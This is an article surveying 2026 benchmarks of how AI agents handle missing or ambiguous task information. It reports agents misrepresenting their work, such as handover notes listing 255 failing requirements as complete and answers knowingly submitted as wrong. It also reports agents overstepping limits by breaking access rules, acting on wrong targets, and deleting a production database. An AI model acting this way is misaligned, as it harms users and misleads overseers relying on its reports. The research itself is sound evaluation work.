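The gain per question falls quickly as the agent asks more, which the average does not show. Going from the executive to no description added 62 questions and 6.6 points, or about 0.11 points per question. Going from no description to the supervisor added 80 questions and 2.3 points, or about 0.03 points per question. By the ask-or-guess rule, those last 80 questions are worth asking only if the user's time has very little value.

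Sonnet asked more than twice as many questions with the supervisor note as with the executive note, so how often it asks is easy to change. It also targeted its questions reasonably well, asking about once per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the supervisor was waiting, and about once every five runs when the gap was benign and the user was the executive. A judge model found more fault with other models. Among runs with questions, it marked 38% of GPT-5.2's as asking too much and 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's as asking too little. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one.

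### Unclear goals, context and permissions

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of gaps on a larger scale. It adapts 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting directory permissions, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has a full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the required result. The context covers the inputs, the sources and how to submit the work. The constraints are rules about what the agent may do or access.

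Five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Zhipu (the developer of GLM-5.3) each ran in four harnesses, with three attempts at every version of every task, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as complete if the agent produced the required output and took the required steps, compliant if the agent broke none of the restrictions in the full version of the task, and successful if it was both complete and compliant. The table gives percentages, and its last column is an estimate because nobody replied to the agents' questions.

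| Version | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
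| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points and unclear context cut it by 51.3. Unclear context also caused the largest increase in tokens (units of text) processed, about 67,000 more per run than with full information, probably because agents were searching through possible sources. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0.

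This result seems to conflict with LHAW because the two studies use the word "constraint" differently. In LHAW, removing a constraint lowered GPT-5.2's pass@3 on MCP-Atlas from 100% to 33%. LHAW counts thresholds and filters as constraints, and an agent that doesn't know which customers to include cannot produce the right list. The constraints in AM-Bench are mostly limits on access, and an agent can finish the job without knowing them. The manager's export request leaves out both kinds, a row limit and a permission rule.

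The harness also greatly affected how often agents asked. Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47% of its runs in NullClaw and in 3% in another harness, OpenClaw. A model's rate of asking in one harness is therefore poor evidence of its general tendency to ask.

### Estimating the value of unanswered questions

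To estimate what replies would have achieved, Huang and colleagues compared each run that contained a question with full-information runs of the same task, model and harness. Let J be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let C be 1 if the agent asked anything and 0 if not. Let F be the success rate in the matching full-information runs. The estimated result is

(1 − C)J + CF

If an agent asked a question during a run, the run's actual result is replaced with the full-information success rate. Other runs keep their actual results. The average gain is therefore the share of runs with a question multiplied by the average increase in those runs. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and the substitution raised success in those runs by about 76 percentage points. The overall gain is 0.318 × 76, or about 24 points, which raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%.

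When the constraints were missing, the substitution raised success by about 65 points in runs where the agent asked a question. But agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, so the overall gain was 3.2 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that clarification would leave most constraint violations unresolved. This conclusion applies to the questions these agents chose to ask. If an agent had asked about permissions in every run and received complete answers, the same method would have given it the success rate it had with full information.

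The estimate could be too high because it assumes that a single question recovers all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also ignores any violation the agent committed before asking. The estimate could instead be too low because these agents had no user to talk to, and one of the harnesses, Codex, was running in its non-interactive mode. With a real user, they might have asked more.

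The lack of replies also accounts for part of the 57.2-point drop in measured completion. When an agent sensibly stopped to ask what the goal was, it received no answer and the run counted as incomplete. With GLM-5.3 in Codex, this happened in 55 of 141 runs with a missing goal.

### How artificial gaps differ from real ones

AM-Bench reports zero successes with missing constraints, but this result should be interpreted with care because of how the agents are scored. In one task, the agent must find three meeting slots and draft an invitation. The full instructions forbid it to open protected profiles or "validation packets", and the tool that fetches the packet carries a warning that it exposes credentials. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warning, and instructs the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful. An agent that opens the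 packet is therefore following its instructions, but Huang and colleagues still score it against the original ban.

The result shows that users can't rely on these agents to guess an unstated restriction. It is only weak evidence that the agents are careless with restrictions, because they had little reason to suspect one existed. The versions with ambiguous constraints are somewhat fairer because they keep a ban on clearly secret material, but their tool descriptions still present the forbidden files as part of the normal submission process. Agents complied in 46.6% of runs in these versions.

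Some of the unclear goals are just as artificial. One task is to count the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the instruction is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", which seems to let the agent choose, but the grader still accepts only the line count. The version with a missing goal includes the file name and what not to do with the file, but no task. Few people would send such a message, and the agent's best response would probably be to ask what they wanted.

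Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their own summaries with issues from the original SWE-bench that human reviewers had marked as underspecified. The real issues contained more code snippets, error messages, links and unfinished thoughts. The summaries lost most of this and kept, on average, about 18% of the full issue's words. Gaps that large should be easy to notice, so the models' poor detection is stronger evidence of a weakness. But the summaries also lack clues that an agent could use to work out the answer, so results based on them probably understate how well agents can infer what a real user left unsaid.

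The researchers had good reason not to use the real issues, since nobody has written verified complete versions of them for a full-information comparison run. The experiment needs a gap with one known answer, and an experimenter can guarantee that only by removing the information deliberately. Real users, however, sometimes haven't decided what they want, so no question will retrieve the answer. The experiment also removes the information from the first message, whereas many real gaps appear only during the work, as in the tasks that Elfeki and colleagues built.

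The size of the loss depends heavily on how much the experimenter removes and what remains for the agent to search. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removes information from 750 short programming problems, which have no surrounding project to consult. According to the blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, success fell from 89% to 9%, compared with a fall from 70% to 55% for Edwards and Schuster's repository tasks. Readers can compare models on the same altered tasks, but they can learn little about the agents by comparing the size of the drop between benchmarks. The blog post also reports that the altered problems scored 4.12 for naturalness, close to the 4.25 for real Stack Overflow questions. This suggests that the wording is realistic, but a request can sound natural and still omit something that real users would have mentioned.

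Simulated users make asking easier than it would be with real users. In the main Ambig-SWE comparison, the agent's instructions stated that the user was holding back helpful details. In LHAW, the simulated user answers only questions about the removed pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment, so the agent can tell from the reply whether it has found the gap. Li and colleagues compared 200 decisions by their simulated user with those of a language model acting as judge, and the two agreed on 193. This indicates that the simulated user recognizes relevant questions, but a real manager might misunderstand the same questions.

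Scores are much lower when the simulated user is less cooperative. In SWE-Interact, a benchmark from Scale Labs modelled on real coding sessions, the user starts with a vague request and reveals the rest gradually. The best models solved about 50% of the tasks when they received everything at once and 25% in the interactive version. The simulated user also adds new constraints and asks for revisions, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of missing information.

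## Experiments in which the gaps appear during the work

An agent can, in principle, find the gap in a shortened bug report by reading the report carefully, but many real gaps appear only during the work. Suppose the manager's export ticket asks for a list of "active customers", which sounds clear. The database has one column for each customer's last login and another for their last payment, and either could define "active". The agent can't know to ask which one the manager means until it opens the database and sees both columns.

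Gaps that appear during the work are harder to handle. The agent has to notice them while it is busy with something else, often after it has made decisions that depend on the answer, and questions asked at the start will miss them. The code that reveals a gap also tends to suggest a way to fill it. If another page of the application defines active customers by last login, the agent can copy that definition and move on. Such gaps are also closer to what happens in ordinary work, since people usually write requests without checking the code or the database.

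HiL-Bench, a benchmark released by Elfeki and colleagues in April 2026, deliberately includes gaps of this kind. To check whether agents could spot them from the request alone, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no access to the database or its documentation. Its blocker recall was 11%, compared with 63% when it had that access. Recall fell least for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. The check covered only one model and only the database tasks. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the simulated user rejects vague questions, and an agent that has not seen the database can hardly ask precise ones. Still, the size of the drop suggests that most of the gaps become apparent only during the work.

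### How HiL-Bench plants its gaps

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half come from BIRD, a set of plain-language questions that the agent answers by writing SQL database queries. The researchers chose tasks that leading models could solve about 90% of the time with full information. Annotators then altered the requests, and often the underlying code or data, to create 1,131 blockers, nearly four per task.

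Missing information accounts for 42% of the blockers. One task, for example, requires counting "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions. One request for statistics about schools in northern California names schools in the south.

The researchers tried to prevent agents from guessing the missing answers or finding them in the project. They rejected any blocker whose answer was a common default, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer would try that first. The answer could not appear in the code, documents, data or tests, and the researchers removed the project's edit history so that agents could not look it up. They then ran reference models on each task, requiring a success rate of no more than 5% when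 the models had nobody to ask, and close to 90% for at least one model when all the answers were supplied. Human reviewers also checked that the gaps resembled those in real tickets.

These precautions make failures easier to interpret, but they also limit what HiL-Bench can test. In a real project, an agent can often find missing information by exploring. In HiL-Bench, exploring can only reveal that the information is missing. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent asks when it has no alternative, but not how well it infers what the user left unsaid.

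The agent uses a tool called ask_human to ask the simulated user questions. The language model Llama 3.3 70B plays this user. The researchers tested Llama on questions people had already labelled. When it accepted a question as relevant, it was right 97% of the time, and it recognized 91% of the relevant questions. The simulated user answers at most one blocker per question, so an agent can't settle all its doubts in a single message, as it might with a real manager.

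### Scoring the questions

The researchers combine blocker recall and question precision into a single score, Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent gains little by asking the user a very large number of questions. Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

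The formula gives precision and recall equal weight, however disruptive the questions or harmful the mistakes. Under the ask-or-guess rule, 50 questions might be justified to avoid a data leak, while five might be too many for a throwaway script. A high Ask-F1 also doesn't guarantee success. An agent that asks only four questions and resolves four of the five blockers scores 89% but fails the task.

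### Results for early-2026 models

Elfeki and colleagues tested four models that were among the leading ones in early 2026, using the SWE-agent harness. Newer models have since far surpassed their scores. The success rates below are pass@3, and all columns except the last are percentages. GPT-5.3-Codex is a model, not the Codex harness.

| Model | Success with full information | Success with ask_human | Blocker recall | Question precision | Questions per task |
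|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86 | 17 | 23 | 38 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 34 | 60 | 47 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 38 | 62 | 62 | 4.5 |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72 | 3 | 26 | 69 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 64 | 2 | 31 | 61 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | 7 | 38 | 57 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 12 | 36 | 28 | 4.7 |

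With full information, the models solved between 64% and 91% of the tasks. When they had to ask for missing information, the best result was 38% on the database tasks and 12% on the software tasks. These scores are low partly because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task.

The two GPT models asked too few questions to do well. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task. These tasks have four blockers on average, so it could have resolved only about a quarter of the blockers even if every question had been good. Opus asked enough questions in both halves of the benchmark, but nearly three-quarters of its questions on the software tasks missed the planted gaps.

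All the models except the two GPT models had much lower recall on the software tasks than on the database tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know so much about common engineering practice that they fill a gap in a software task with a standard solution. A phrase like "quick pit stops" has no standard definition, so the gap is easier to recognize. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the GPT models, whose recall was higher on software. If it is right, general knowledge can help an agent guess but also make it less likely to ask.

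### Different ways of failing

The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classify more than 3,600 failed runs by how the agents failed. The GPT models tended to make a wrong assumption early and act on it confidently. In one database task, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". Giving these models someone to ask made little difference, because they rarely detected that they needed to ask.

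Opus explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the other models, and often never took the decisive step. It sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that detecting uncertainty and resolving it are separate skills. They report that Opus knowingly submitted a bad answer in 45% of its "alignment" failures, which are runs in which an agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That is only nine of 20 runs, and in those runs Opus had nobody to ask. With ask_human available, it still knowingly submitted a bad answer in eight of 20, which is better evidence that the skills are separate, though the sample is still small.

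Gemini changed the most when it could ask a user, at least on the database tasks. Among its failures in using tools, the share in which it never made the crucial call fell from 56% to 18%, while the share in which it made the call incorrectly rose from 38% to 82%. But the total number of these failures fell from 50 to 17, so the number of incorrect calls also fell, from 19 to 14. If the two conditions had similar numbers of runs, access to a user made both problems less common. The researchers instead interpret the change as one kind of failure replacing another.

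Elfeki and colleagues argue that each model family has a stable pattern of failure, which would suggest that the pattern comes from how developers trained it. The evidence comes mostly from the database tasks. On the software tasks, the models' failures looked much more alike, and the researchers found no run in which an agent said the task was impossible. They attribute the problem to a lack of suitable training, and a smaller model improved when they rewarded it for asking good questions.

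### The same tasks in commercial harnesses

Most people use agents through commercial harnesses instead of SWE-agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Scale Labs published in May, ran HiL-Bench tasks in four other harnesses: Claude Code with Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-source OpenCode with GLM-5.1.

The researchers first left the default instructions in place. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity each have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, and they added one to OpenCode. The agents hardly used these tools, in some cases because the harness discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to implementation. That is a serious obstacle on HiL-Bench, where most gaps appear only after the work has begun.

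The researchers then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, repeated it in the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), and gave all the agents the ask_human tool. Codex's pass@3 rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%.

Codex and Claude Code responded to different wording. Codex responded to commands, such as a warning that it would fail the task if it did not ask. Under the most forceful version, its average number of questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same version raised Claude Code's average by only 0.9, and its pass@3 reached 12%. Claude Code responded better to stricter rules about when it could skip a question. The original guidance let agents skip a question if they could find the answer in the codebase. When the guidance no longer let them skip one even if the code implied the answer, Claude Code's success rate rose by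 about a fifth. The same change did not help Codex, which was already asking close to its maximum.

The Codex result is good evidence that the agent had an ability it was not using. Without retraining, GPT-5.5 solved seven times as many tasks when the set-up encouraged it to ask. But the researchers changed the tools as well as the instructions, and the agents used the added tool much more readily than the built-in ones, so not all of the gain came from a greater willingness to ask. If Codex's own tool was unavailable during implementation, some of the improvement came from giving the agent a way to ask.

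It is harder to tell what held Claude Code back. A strong habit of working things out from the code would explain its low score better than Opus 4.7 being unable to recognize the gaps. The agent asked few questions even when told that it must, and it improved when the researchers forbade it to work things out this way. A general inability to ask also seems unlikely, because the previous version, Opus 4.6, asked nearly five questions per software task in SWE-agent. The comparison can't separate the model's effect from the harness's, because each commercial harness ran with a different model. But the harness clearly matters, since GPT-5.5 asked early in SWE-agent and explored first in Codex.

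An agent's measured ability therefore depends on the wording of the instruction, and one prompt can make an agent look incapable of behaviour that another would have produced. The best prompt for HiL-Bench may also work poorly in real projects. Ignoring answers implied by the code makes sense in the benchmark, where annotators have made sure that the code contains none, but in an ordinary project it would lead an agent to ask the manager about a file format that three other pages already use.

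Instructions did not fully close the gap for any agent. Agents with full information usually solve 80% to 90% of HiL-Bench tasks, but Codex with the instructions solved only 53%. Most of the agents' questions were relevant, but the agents missed many of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues conclude that knowing when to ask is harder for these agents than asking well.

### Ambiguity in the middle of a search

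The same problem arises when an agent searches the web. Suppose a user asks where the composer of a director's 1990s war film was born, but the director made two such films. The agent finds out about the second film only by searching. If it picks the wrong one, its next searches will return accurate facts about the wrong composer.

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, DiscoBench, from questions that take several searches to answer. At one to three steps in each question, they replaced a detail that identified a single answer with one that was false or fit several answers. The benchmark has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 of these gaps. At each step, the agent can search, ask a simulated user or answer. If it asks about the gap, the user supplies a fact that identifies the intended answer.

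The researchers tested 11 models, first without telling them that the questions might be ambiguous. The best, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43% of the questions correctly, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41%. On versions without the ambiguities, the two scored 71% and 81%. Even these models asked fewer than one clarifying question per task, although the tasks have more than two gaps on average.

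A second prompt told the agents to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Across the ten models with usable results under both prompts, the average F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45% to 65%, but accuracy rose only from 29% to 34%. Gemini recovered about 31% of the accuracy it had lost to ambiguity, Doubao 25% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 9%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions as before and became slightly less accurate. The gains were small partly because an agent can resolve the first ambiguity and still go wrong at the next.

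As in HiL-Bench, a model could ask good questions but ask few of them. About 95% of the clarifying questions from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max were on target, one of the best results in the study. But it asked only 0.07 questions per task under the first prompt, or about 15 in the whole test, so the 95% is a rough estimate. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, but only 61% of its questions led to progress.

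Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did when they reached an ambiguous step. The table gives the average success rate of nine models on 146 such steps.

| Behaviour | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessed after little or no searching | 56.5 |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9 |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4 |

Agents that searched repeatedly before guessing did worse than those that guessed quickly. The researchers think this is because repeated searching often means the agent has found several candidates. It has noticed the ambiguity but keeps searching, though only the user can say which film they had in mind. More searching may even hurt if it turns up another film and draws the agent away from an obvious candidate that was right.

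The comparison doesn't prove that searching causes the lower score, because agents chose how much to search and probably searched more at difficult steps, where any guess was more likely to be wrong. The difference is under five percentage points, and one of the nine models did slightly better after repeated searching. The advantage of asking is much clearer because it was large for every model. Part of that advantage comes from the test's design, since the simulated user always has the deciding fact and gives it when asked.

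How easily agents detected a gap also depended on its kind. False details were often easier to detect, probably because the search results contradicted them. Agents had more trouble when several people, films or companies fitted the description, or when the question did not specify a standard for ranking them. In those cases nothing they found looked wrong, so they could keep working from the first plausible answer until they finished.

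### Requirements scattered across a company

In HiL-Bench and DiscoBench, one simulated user has all the answers, but in a company an agent may first have to find out who knows what. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark, published in November, that places coding agents in a simulated software organization with 26 colleagues, each with particular responsibilities and limited knowledge. Each of the 101 assignments uses a different real software project.

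*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the study, describes the assignments. The agent receives a briefing of about 200 words and has eight hours to finish. It can consult a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code changes, but the requirements are spread over an average of six colleagues. It must collect them, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average.

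The sources are also unreliable, as they often are in a real company. Some documents describe plans that the team abandoned long ago, and others contradict the chats (Antipov, 2026, *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач*). Colleagues may know only part of the answer, refer the agent to someone else or delay replying.

Of the eleven models evaluated, GPT-6 Astra fully completed eight of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, although they passed 62.9% and 63.8% of the tests for new features, respectively. None of the other models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent almost no messages to its colleagues and learned only about 2% of the requirements they held.

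An assignment counts as complete only if the agent meets every requirement without breaking anything that already worked, so an agent can do most of the job well and get no credit. An agent could fail because it never learned of a requirement or because it could not implement one. The researchers distinguished these causes in two ways.

They first ran a full-information condition, giving GPT-6 Astra and ByteDance's Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, and Astra reached nearly 79%, but neither completed any more assignments. Failure to gather requirements thus accounts for about 43% of the tests Astra originally failed (16 of 37 points). It failed the rest even with a complete specification. The unchanged number of completed assignments is weaker evidence, because a modest improvement would be hard to detect with only eight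 successes out of 101.

The researchers also traced individual requirements through the runs, but only for Opus 5.5. In 56% of the failed tests that they could link to a requirement, the agent knew the requirement but did not implement it correctly. This is close to the result for Astra, which was obtained with a different method. The percentages are approximate because GPT-6 Astra classified the agent's behaviour.

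On average, Opus sent 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board to the colleague responsible for it. Yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it did not always follow up. Colleagues asked it to wait 450 times, and in 153 of those cases it never returned to the question. HiL-Bench can't reveal this weakness because its simulated user always replies immediately.

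HiL-Bench and SWE-CoWork therefore point to different bottlenecks. HiL-Bench uses tasks that models could already do with full information, so most of the remaining failures came from not asking. SWE-CoWork's jobs are much larger, and agents lose track of requirements at every stage, even after learning them, so better questions would help but would not be enough.

Agents in simulated companies don't always score so low. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 workdays in which an agent handles routine duties and a project that depends on colleagues, while new events keep arriving. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays without a prohibited action, and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models scored below 20%. These scores are not comparable with those on SWE-CoWork's long programming jobs, because the work is mostly office procedure and the agent has a company handbook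 to consult.

In SWE-CoWork, a manager relying on the agents' own reports would often not have known what was missing. Opus 5.5 stopped in 49 runs with part of the assignment unfinished. Its handover notes listed 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them failed their tests.

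## Tests of what agents assume when they do not ask

Users often prefer an agent to fill gaps by inferring what they want rather than asking. The manager who requested an export button does not want questions about its position or colour, because a competent developer would copy the buttons already there. HiL-Bench does not allow this kind of inference. Other tests let agents make assumptions, then check how often those assumptions are right and what happens when they are wrong.

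### Recognizing ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels 575 of them as ambiguous and the rest as unambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Su and Cardie prompted the models to answer each question in one condition and to judge whether it was ambiguous in another. They also repeated both conditions with relevant Wikipedia passages added to the prompt.

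The values in the table are percentages. The first two columns come from the judging condition without passages, and the last two show how often a model asked a clarifying question when it should have answered.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called unambiguous questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
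| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The models are old. The paper gives the version of the two Claude models as 3.5 in most places and 4.5 in one table.

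Nine of the ten models called most of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but none asked about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models know about the ambiguity and don't show it. Judging by the second column, "know" seems too strong. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the unambiguous ones, so its judgment barely distinguished the two groups. Claude Sonnet separated them best, with a difference of only 24 percentage points. GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the dataset's rewritten questions ambiguous, although each rewrite was meant to have a single reading. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about 62% of the unambiguous ones.

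The wording of the prompts probably widened the gap between how often the model judged a question ambiguous and how often it asked for clarification. One prompt told the model to answer, which discourages asking, and the other listed several ways a question can be ambiguous, which encourages the model to find ambiguity.

Adding passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but the models asked clarifying questions even less often. Claude Haiku's rate of asking fell by half and Claude Sonnet's almost to zero. Six of the ten models also became less likely to call an ambiguous question ambiguous. A passage about the 1982 film doesn't show which film the user means, but it makes one answer easy to give. Su and Cardie think the models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. If so, coding agents may have the same problem, since the project they are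 working on is full of material that suggests an answer.

When the models correctly judged a question ambiguous, they cited scope less often than human annotators did. Scope means how much of something the question covers, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with continents or individual battles. An agent faces the same kind of ambiguity when "export" could mean the filtered rows or the whole dataset.

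### Unstated requirements in real requests

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents infer requirements from a codebase. They collected 113 bug fixes and 50 new features from 31 Python and Java projects, kept the original wording of each request, and reconstructed what it had left unsaid. They first interviewed ten software engineers about the information developers need before they start, and sorted the answers into six categories, such as functional intent and naming conventions. GPT-5.4 then examined each request, the discussion around it, the developers' finished code and the tests, and proposed unstated requirements. Two of the researchers reviewed every proposed requirement. The tasks average 4.5 unstated requirements each.

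One task comes from OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning data. The agent must fix a bug that removes spaces at the edges of cells when a user imports tab-separated files, even with trimming turned off. The request omits the requirement that comma-separated files still import as before, so an agent that changes the code shared by both formats could fix the bug but break comma-separated imports.

The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models each, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, and made two attempts at every task. The agents had nobody to ask. They solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination, Kimi K3 in OpenCode, solved 49.7%.

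GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each failed run alongside the unstated requirements and a reference plan, then assigned the failure to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. Depending on the model and harness, agents failed at understanding the requirements in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, at planning in 5.5% to 17.8%, and at writing the code in 7.4% to 37.4%. Failures at the first two stages occurred in 46.7% of all runs and made up about two-thirds of the failures.

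The harness affected where agents failed more than how often they succeeded. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code. In Claude Code, two-thirds of its failures began with a missed requirement, compared with 44% in Codex, where it made many more coding errors.

The judge model's labels matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled failures, so the labelling seems sound. But the method favours the first stage, because a run in which the agent misses a requirement and also writes faulty code counts only as a requirement failure. Zhou and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the missing requirements supplied, so the study doesn't show how many of those runs would have succeeded. In SWE-CoWork, Xuan supplied the missing requirements, and GPT-6 Astra still failed more than half of the tests it had failed before.

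Another difficulty is that the researchers worked out the requirements partly from the developers' finished code. They checked that the evidence supported each requirement, but this doesn't show that an agent could have inferred it from the request and the old code. Some requirements may have been the developers' own choices, like the exact wording of the scikit-learn warning, which even a careful agent could not have inferred.

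The study also measured how many of the unstated requirements each agent's record covered. All three harnesses did best on the general purpose of the change and worse on details of implementation. Codex covered only 42% of the points about code structure and naming, and 42% of those about the meaning of data structures. An agent can often learn such details by reading neighbouring code, so exploring the code better would probably help more than asking the user. The coverage figures are a rough guide, however, and may depend partly on how much an agent writes down. OpenCode's records covered 44% of the points about where to make changes, against 80% for Claude Code, yet OpenCode solved slightly more tasks on average.

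### Acting on the wrong target

A reviewer can catch a missed requirement in a code change before anyone uses the code, but an agent that works directly on a live system may act without review. In 2026, an agent assigned a task in a test environment at PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used incidents like this one to build UnderSpecBench. It has 69 families of system-administration tasks, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target and two levels of possible damage. The description of the target ranges from the name of one object to something as vague as "the old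 one" when several objects fit. The system and the correct action stay the same across all 32 versions.

The agents could run commands without approval. A program compared the system's state before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed an object other than the intended one. It recorded excess scope if the agent went outside the authorized area or used a broader or more destructive command than necessary, even on the right object. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and committed neither violation.

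| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope | Either violation | Either violation, when the agent acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 58 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 56 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 56 | 44.5 |
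| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 68 | 31.8 |

All figures are percentages of all runs, except in the second-to-last column, which excludes runs in which the agent did nothing. The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% comes from that column. Agents committed a violation in 27% to 46% of all runs.

Vagueness about the target did the most harm. When agents acted on an instruction that named a unique target, they did so safely 68% of the time and hit a wrong target 10% of the time. At the vaguest level, those figures were 9% and 75%. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, reducing safe success from 51% to 29%. Agents can often work out what a loosely worded instruction means if they know exactly which object it concerns.

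The 9% is evidence that agents act when they should stop. It is not a fair measure of how well they infer, because at the vaguest level there may be nothing to infer from. Agents acted in 71% of runs with a unique target and still acted in 60% at the vaguest level, where DeepSeek V4 acted in 81%. DeepSeek V4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, mainly because it acted more often than the others.

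Asking more questions did not always reduce harm. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it committed violations at almost the same rate and had fewer safe successes. It seems to have asked the extra questions where it would otherwise have acted correctly or stopped silently, while its harmful actions continued. Ji and colleagues recommend choosing a harness with a built-in tool for asking the user. Such a tool may turn a silent stop into a useful question, but their results don't show that it prevents damage.

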